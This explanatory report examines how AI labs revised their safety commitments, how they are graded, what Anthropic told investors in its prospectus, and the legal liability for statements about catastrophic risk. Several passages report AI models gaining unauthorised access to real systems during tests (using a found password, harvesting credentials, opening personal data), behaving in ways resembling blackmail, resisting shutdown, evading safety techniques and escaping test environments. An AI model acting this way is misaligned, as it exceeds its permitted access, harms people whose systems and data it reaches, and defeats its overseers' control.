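| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | If a model neared a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause work or add other protections | Its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend" on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do little for society unless every developer uses them | The institute's reviewers called such changes "moving the goalposts" |
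| Anthropic, March 2025 | It would define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | It dropped this commitment | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups | Critics accused it of quietly backing away from an early promise |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards | It "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The risk may already have changed by then, and OpenAI would announce any change and stay more protective than the rival | Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had also dropped tests of fine-tuned models without listing the change |
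| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind | It recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | A pause by one developer could leave the least careful ones setting the pace | Many outsiders saw a broken promise |

Exceptions that let a company keep going spread among the labs, just as the frameworks had. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Within the next six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own clauses about competitors.

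Companies also invite suspicion when they change a safety standard days before they have to meet it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next safety level, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic's explanation, which may be correct, was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

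Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic gave several reasons for it. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Government action had also been slow, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible without government help. Anthropic said that defining those levels so that they were easy to meet would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

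Anthropic gave the press a simpler explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Both conditions were foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is only useful if it holds when competitors keep going, because pausing would be easy if everyone else did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also asks why any other lab should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one. Anthropic did at least announce the change openly, before it had reached the later levels. One defender of the rewrite conceded that people had easily come to see the policy as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

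Anthropic's current policy still promises to hold back a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match competitors' safeguards if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition will seldom hold. The second would fail if a single competitor with a comparable model were careless.

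The change soon had practical consequences. The policy's threshold for AI research is met if AI doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one was about a single model and the other about the company's direction.

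Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required safeguards at a similar threshold. The current policy recommends that the industry be able to show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic's own plan at that point is less demanding. The company promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, systematic checks on Claude's behaviour and published risk reports, but it doesn't guarantee that these will be enough.

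Three weeks later Anthropic did slow down, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in such a close race. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much damage, though it doesn't prove that they liked it. That makes the delay a weaker signal of commitment than if the shares had fallen.

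### Scoring the promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over half. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%.

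The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, but an outside auditor could confirm them without publishing the details. The White House had created no mechanism for such audits, and much of the wording was too vague to show what would count as keeping the promise.

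The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly. A panel of AI academics and governance experts reads public material and the companies' survey answers, according to Fortune's (2025) account of the previous edition. In the summer 2026 edition, the panel graded nine companies in six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

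| Company | Overall result, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Fourth, up from sixth |
| xAI | F, seventh, down from fourth |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The numerical scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), which cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers.

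The institute ranked Anthropic first in July and condemned it in November. These judgements are compatible, because a company can have better safety practices than its competitors and still be doing something too dangerous. The index can't show whether the race to the top works, because it compares the companies with one another, not with a world in which Anthropic never existed. The institute also campaigns against building superintelligence, so the evidence behind a grade deserves more weight than the grade itself.

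Under its rewritten policy, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build a method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A specific target with a date is easier to check than a general promise to be careful, but Anthropic both chose this target and judged whether it had met it.

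### When ordinary progress looks like safety

A company can also win credit with safety researchers by safetywashing, which means presenting product or capability work as a contribution to safety. In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues studied how safety benchmarks make this possible.

The researchers began with dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine these into one capability score for each model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then measured how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. A correlation near 1 means that the models that look safest on the benchmark are the most capable ones.

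Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, as did scores on a test of moral judgement. A lab that trains a bigger model can therefore expect better results on both without extra safety work, and can then report them as progress on safety. But more capable models did worse on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a good result there would probably have required deliberate effort.

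When the correlation is high, labs would probably improve the property anyway, so an improvement is weak evidence of how much they care about safety. The property can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. The study examined benchmarks and didn't show that any company had set out to mislead people with them.

Ren and other researchers followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test that measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. It first establishes what a model treats as true when nothing is at stake, then pressures the model to say something else. A wrong answer doesn't count as a lie if it matches what the model treats as true. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so a company couldn't improve its honesty score just by building a bigger model.

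*The MisAnthropic Statement* more broadly accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. One test is whether the company pays for safety work that wouldn't also help sell its products. Nolan reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Taking engineers off model-building slows development in a close race. Some of their new work still serves the business, since customers want models that follow instructions and investors want the models protected from theft. Monitoring Anthropic's internal use of AI is a better test, because few customers would notice if the company neglected it.

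## Do companies tell investors the same thing as everyone else?

In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors about most of the dangers its leaders describe in essays and interviews, but it used more guarded language and gave no estimate of how likely the worst of them is. It also said its business needs AI that speeds up AI research, although Dario Amodei had questioned whether anyone should pursue such AI. Large listed technology companies tell investors much less about catastrophe, even though some of their senior people signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

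Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors, the section in which a company lists what could harm its business, take up 93 of the 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX's took up 38 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

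The length of Anthropic's risk section is poor evidence of frankness. Meta's prospectus dates from 2012, and risk sections have grown since then. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words even though it had no comparable danger to describe. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as computing contracts, large customers and an unusual share structure.

Still, a careless claim is riskier in a prospectus than in a blog. The State of AI wrote that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", but companies can face lawsuits over what they tell investors.

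### The chance of catastrophe

In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's lawyers would word a warning about the end of civilisation, which it called "a doozy of a risk factor". The central passage in the prospectus was one long sentence, which DMNews quoted in full in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

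Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% within ten years. The sentence in the prospectus would be just as accurate if the chance were one in a million. Someone who read only the prospectus would learn that some people at Anthropic are worried, but not that its chief executive puts the chance at 10% or more.

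Anthropic had ordinary reasons to leave the number out. Companies rarely attach probabilities to their risk factors, and Amodei's range is a personal judgement that nobody can derive from data. Lawyers may also have worried about giving future opponents a number to quote. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that the company warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". But Anthropic could still have reported that its chief executive had made the estimate. The number was already public, but many people who buy shares don't follow AI closely enough to know it.

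The company was more direct about the scale of possible harm when it discussed insurance. According to Nolan, it warned that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than any single insurer, or even the whole industry, could cover.

### Who might cause it

Anthropic named much the same sources of risk to investors as to everyone else: models that act on their own, people who misuse them, and authoritarian governments. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, had also listed AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI. The prospectus partly covered this, since Chakravorti found that it listed the concentration of power in the industry as a risk. Anthropic also warned that a serious accident with a competitor's model could expose every lab to public anger and sweeping rules.

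Anthropic told investors about specific incidents involving its own models. Mills reported that four models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. One used a password it had found to gain administrator privileges, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

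Amodei made bolder forecasts elsewhere. According to Ortutay, he warned in September that in as little as six months to a year, an AI might be able to command enough agents to seize control of the whole internet. But an actual incident is better evidence than a forecast, so on this point Anthropic gave investors at least as much reason to worry as it gave the public.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic mostly told investors that it would not slow down alone, consistent with the conditional pause in its June essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would follow the rest of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

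The company also warned that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company that always waited until its safeguards were ready would have less need for this warning, though lawyers also include such warnings to cover unlikely cases.

Amodei promised more in a speech than Anthropic had promised in writing. On the day the shares began trading, he said the company would pace its work on its AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are ...", and would not bend to business or political pressure. The passages DMNews quoted include no condition about competitors.

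The training delay Anthropic announced within two weeks didn't depend on competitors either. Mowshowitz had complained that the prospectus played down how much the company would give up for safety, and the delay suggests he was right. A company selling shares has a reason to play this down, because buyers may pay less for a firm that says it will stop work whenever it is worried.

### Self-improving AI as a danger and a plan

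In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that people must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". A month later, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presented it to investors as its core plan. He reported that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve it.

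In the October filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, and in November it told investors that it had met that definition. By then, Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code.

Anthropic told investors about the dangers of AI, although Max Tegmark accused it of having "two faces". In remarks quoted by the Future of Life Institute, he said that its executives warned in public of systems nobody could control, while in private they boasted to investors that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". But the share sale was not private, since anyone can read its prospectus. Anthropic also warned investors that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Its models were doing more and more of its research, including safety research, and it acknowledged that misaligned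 models could undermine that work. It added that models were getting better at evading some of its safety techniques, so the company might become worse at measuring how well aligned they are.

The public had also heard about the benefits, because Anthropic's June essay gave many figures on how much faster Claude made the company's work. Investors and the public could therefore both learn about the danger and the benefits.

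The phrase "if at all" implies that Anthropic might decide against building self-improving AI, but a company that expects to fail without it has very little freedom to make that choice. The argument that somebody less careful would build it anyway is a reason to do the work carefully, but it also makes not building it sound like an option the company doesn't expect to use.

### Candid, or trying to sound normal?

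Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning" and wrote that no company in modern history had included such extreme existential warnings in its risk factors. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had already described the planned wording as extraordinary for a company seeking to profit from the same technology.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, objected that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated misaligned models mostly as an everyday engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

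Mills compared Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares to the public, and the filing is remarkable by that standard. Mowshowitz, writing for people who already knew Anthropic well, judged the filing against the danger as he understands it. The filing is mild compared with what Amodei and Hubinger say elsewhere. Their statements are the more relevant comparison for whether investors heard the same message as everyone else, and they show that investors heard a weaker message about the likelihood of extinction.

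Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, also argued that Anthropic counted harms only where they might hurt the company itself. By his reading, it mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people have stopped using. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about how its products could harm everyone else.

A prospectus exists to inform investors, so his complaint is mainly about the kind of document it is. Some of the harms he lists, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that flagged innocent people, came from other organisations' systems. But Anthropic has invited this sort of criticism. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's purpose as developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' interests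 against those of the people its conduct affects.

Anthropic also told investors that its positions on safety could hurt the business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the possible consequences it listed included investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. The company said it expected to keep speaking out. It didn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September.

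This is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic's warnings are just advertising, because the company told people buying its shares that the warnings could cost them money. However, risk factors cover only what might go wrong, so they leave out any benefit Anthropic gets from talking about safety. Ortutay pointed out that Anthropic tries to attract business customers by stressing how careful it is.

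### The share sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares closed 17% higher, at $97.17, on 19 November, their first day of trading, DMNews reported. The company had earlier set a price range of $70 to $78, according to Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*.

Strong demand doesn't show whether the prospectus was candid. Buyers may have skipped the warnings, disbelieved them, or believed them and bought anyway. They also had the company's finances to consider. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that nearly 2,000 customers were each paying Anthropic at least $1 million a year. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told her readers that fast growth and high margins supported a very high valuation. The $637 billion in computing commitments, with no guarantee that customers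 would stay, counted against it. The share price also rose sharply around the start of December, although the warnings in the prospectus hadn't changed.

Investors could also take warnings of extinction seriously and still pay a high price for an AI company's shares. Extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so an investor who believes there is a 10% chance of it gains no protection by buying a different company's shares. Smaller disasters should affect the price more. If an accident led the government to shut down Anthropic's models while competitors kept selling theirs, Anthropic's shareholders would lose money, but other people's savings would be fine.

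Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital ...". David Sacks wanted the sale paused until somebody had investigated Jacob Coxon's claims.

### What other companies tell investors

OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its listing in 2027. In the operating agreement of its for-profit arm, the company gave earlier investors an unusual warning about losing money that was also a very large claim about the technology. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AI could do most human work.

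Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta include AI among the risk factors in their annual reports, mostly as a source of ordinary business problems. Microsoft warned in 2018 that algorithms might be flawed and data biased. Alphabet warned a few months later that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that would damage its brands. In its report for 2024, Meta listed harmful content, misinformation, discrimination and copyright claims. Yet Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

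In a wider study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found the same emphasis. They searched 539 public documents from 200 listed companies (the 100 largest in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900) for any acknowledgement of 24 risks from AI. They estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledged none of these risks, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none.

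Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Companies may acknowledge discrimination more often than misalignment because courts already punish discrimination, while misalignment has not yet harmed most companies. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it. But investors who hear nothing about a danger are likely to assume that it is small, so silence can reassure them as effectively as optimistic statements.

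The study covered only companies already listed in December 2025, so it left out Anthropic and OpenAI. Its results make Anthropic's filing look more unusual, which supports Mills's reading.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 American annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that named AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most of these companies wrote little about these risks, and many of their warnings were generic. The most common concerns were legal and competitive, such as new regulations or a rival with better AI. 26% of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business. Some of them may have added a standard warning because other companies had one.

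### Comparing two answers from the same organisation

Neither of these studies compares what a company tells different audiences. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) came closer in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, which used responses to the European Commission's consultation on AI rules in 2020 and 2021. They found 348 respondents who had both written a free-text submission and rated their concerns from 0 to 5 in survey questions. An AI model then scored the concern in each text on the same scale.

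Business associations expressed an average of 1.0 point more concern in their texts than in their survey answers. Public authorities and several other groups showed smaller gaps, or expressed less concern in their texts. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest businesses may emphasise risks in public to look responsible. They mention Anthropic as an example of a company that stresses catastrophic risk while offering its own safety framework as a model.

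The researchers don't treat the gap as a measure of intent, and there are good reasons not to. The AI model measured how prominent a concern was in the text, whereas survey respondents rated how strong it was. An association might write at length about a risk because a rule on that risk would affect its members. The survey answers weren't private either, since they went to the same officials and the researchers collected them from the Commission's public website. The gap is also limited evidence about frontier labs, because it concerns business associations and the consultation ended more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

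The scores for safety concern in the two formats were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03). The AI model gave nearly identical scores each time it was given the same text, so random scoring errors don't explain the mismatch. Counting the passages that express worry in a company's prospectus would be an equally unreliable way to find out how worried its leaders are.

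## What happens when the law holds companies to their words?

American law punishes false statements of fact much more readily than bad forecasts or vague praise. Companies therefore have good reason to be accurate about what has already happened and to make few checkable claims about the future.

### What a company risks when it sells shares

A misstatement breaks securities law only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An omission can also break the law if it makes the company's statements misleading. When an event may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so even an unlikely disaster can be material. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $15 billion.

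Investors who sue over an interview or a blog post generally have to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless. But under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material error in its prospectus even if the error was innocent, and most buyers don't have to show that they read the document. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

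If Anthropic's shares fell from their offer price of $83 to $60 and buyers proved a material error, damages could reach $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for the 980 million shares it sold. The company could reduce that amount by showing that some or all of the fall had another cause.

Forecasts also carry more risk in a first share sale. A 1995 law protects listed companies' forecasts if meaningful warnings accompany them, but Congress excluded first share sales from that protection. A company going public has to rely on an older doctrine, under which specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Anthropic is now listed, so it can use the 1995 protection for new forecasts, but OpenAI can't yet.

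Finally, a company mustn't stir up public interest in its shares before it has filed a prospectus, and the regulator may treat publicity as an illegal offer even if it never mentions the shares. Buyers then have a year to demand their money back. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's share sale, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

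A company may still announce simply that it plans to sell shares, as Anthropic did on 1 June 2026, and keep publishing its usual factual information. Three days later, Anthropic published an essay on self-improving AI. It had published essays on AI risk for years, which supports the view that this one was ordinary business. But if critics are right that warnings work as advertising, a warning can raise interest in a company's shares as effectively as a boast.

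### Why the lists of risks are so long

A company that leaves out a risk that later hurts it can face a lawsuit worth billions. Adding a risk takes only a paragraph, and investors rarely sue over a danger that never arrived, so lawyers keep adding more risks. Anthropic's risk section ran to 93 pages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tried to help readers by requiring a summary of no more than two pages whenever the section is longer than 15 pages.

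A long list of risks protects the company whether or not anyone reads it, because if a listed danger occurs, the company can say it warned buyers. Readers need to know which dangers are likely and how bad they would be, but the lists seldom include this information. The summary of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* mentions risks to humanity in the same sentence as the difficulty of replacing Anthropic's directors.

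Specific warnings inform people. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk sections contained more names, dates and amounts.

A company also can't protect itself by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook, now Meta, warned investors in its annual report for 2016 that outsiders could misuse its users' data, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let investors sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the next year without deciding the question. After the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic had a strong legal reason to tell investors that four of its models had broken into real systems during tests, since warning only that models might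 do so would have been risky.

### Praise and checkable claims

Courts call vague praise puffery and don't punish it, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025) describes a case against Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers. An Ohio court found that calling Upstart's model a "fairly magical thing" was loose optimism. But investors could sue over the claim that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional credit scores, because somebody could check that claim.

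A technical term can make a company's boast checkable. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, discuss a suit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise. Executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and capable of "Level 4 autonomy". The court let investors sue over "Level 4", because an engineering standard defines it, but not over "fully driverless", which it found they would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car.

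By this logic, a lab takes little legal risk when it promises "superintelligence", which has no agreed legal or engineering definition. It takes more risk when it publishes a benchmark score or says that a model meets a numbered safety level.

### Penalties for AI washing

In March 2024 the SEC brought its first AI-washing cases, against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. *Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) reports that regulators alleged both had advertised AI abilities they couldn't substantiate. One had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000.

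The Federal Trade Commission pursued DoNotPay for selling "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company paid $193,000. Founders can also face criminal charges. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million for a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he told investors AI completed the purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand.

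Private lawsuits are a larger threat than these fines. Going by figures that Pao and colleagues cite, investors filed about 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Weiner reports that most of the 51 filed over five years alleged that companies had exaggerated their AI, and that the argument has shifted from whether the AI exists to whether it improves the business. For example, investors sued the data company Innodata after a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, accused it of exaggeration. Bloomberg Government reports that the investors alleged Innodata was cutting research spending while promoting its AI. Innodata replied that "state-of-the-art" was puffery, a legal term for praise too vague to sue over.

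None of these cases involved a frontier lab. A frontier lab has real AI and paying customers, so its exaggerations are more likely to be about how well the AI works or how fast it is improving. The understated-risk lawsuits that Bloomberg Government describes concerned ordinary business problems, such as lost web traffic at Reddit.

### False statements about catastrophe

California's SB 53 covers what a company says to anyone, including in essays and interviews. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars a frontier developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its own frontier models, or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

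The ban exempts a statement if the company made it in good faith and it "was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive's sincere belief in an unreasonable claim is therefore no defence. A lab could break the ban by inventing a danger to impress investors or by hiding a real one.

But the ban has gaps. It covers only statements about a company's own frontier models, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 apparently fall below the law's computing threshold. Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is about AI in general, so the ban probably doesn't cover it either. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in roughly every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

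The attorney general also has to learn that a statement was false. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations, and these are the people most likely to know.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule. Pao and colleagues describe it as a ban on materially false or misleading content in what developers send the state, including quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk and serious incident reports due within 72 hours.

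| Kind of statement | When the company is liable | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | A material error or omission, even an innocent one | People who bought the shares |
| Essay, interview or investor call | A material falsehood or half-truth, told knowingly or recklessly | Investors and the SEC |
| Advertising to customers | A deceptive claim about the product | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
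| Statement about catastrophic risk from a frontier model | Materially false or misleading, unless made reasonably and in good faith | California's attorney general |

### Comparing the documents

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, argue that the new state laws create a second danger for companies. Safety filings have to be specific, so investors and regulators can check a company's other statements against them. Suppose a lab's safety report describes an incident-reporting system that covers one family of models. If the lab's chief executive then tells investors that the system covers every product built on its models, that claim contradicts the lab's own report.

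In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it also had to tell regulators what had happened, and the full account came out after California suspended its permit. When investors sued, the court compared the two versions and found them different enough for investors to argue that the public account was false and that the company knew it. The ruling allowed the case to continue but was not a final verdict.

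A Connecticut law could produce similar evidence inside the labs. It requires large developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised reports about catastrophic risk. If the share price later falls sharply because of an accident, investors could use those summaries to argue that the leaders knew their public reassurances were false.

Such comparisons need care. A hostile lawyer could make Anthropic's two November statements about its AI research threshold look contradictory, although one was about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress.

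Outsiders also can't see all the documents. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law, so investors may learn what they contain only through a lawsuit, a leak or action by a regulator.

### Warnings as evidence against the companies

Companies can also face lawsuits over warnings that nobody says are false. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint, which relies on California's law against unfair business practices, alleges that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems, and that the plaintiffs had to divert money from other work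 to respond.

The complaint cites the companies' own acknowledgements of danger. Swenson's examples are Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's remark that it could lead to "civilization destruction". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the non-profits also point to incidents, including cases in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites.

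A warning can show that a company knew about a danger, but not that the danger is real or that the company's conduct is illegal. The incidents are better evidence of harm. The plaintiffs also have to persuade a state judge to halt work that Congress has chosen not to halt. They sued Meta too, although it has said much less about catastrophe than Anthropic has, so a company can be sued even if it says little about the risks.

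Florida's case against OpenAI is more directly about honesty. The state sued in June, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. In its complaint, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also accuses OpenAI of pursuing growth "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". A company that reassures customers while warning everyone else is vulnerable to this argument because its warnings can be used as evidence that it didn't believe its reassurances.

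In September Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reports. The timing doesn't show that the lawsuit caused the pause, since the labs were under pressure from many sides that month.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can also lose government business by speaking out. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most of the change but kept two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. Amodei publicly refused two days later. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced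 that the company was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relied heavily on a four-page justification in which the Pentagon said the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

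On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The dissenting judge didn't address the question of speech, but thought the law didn't authorise the designation.

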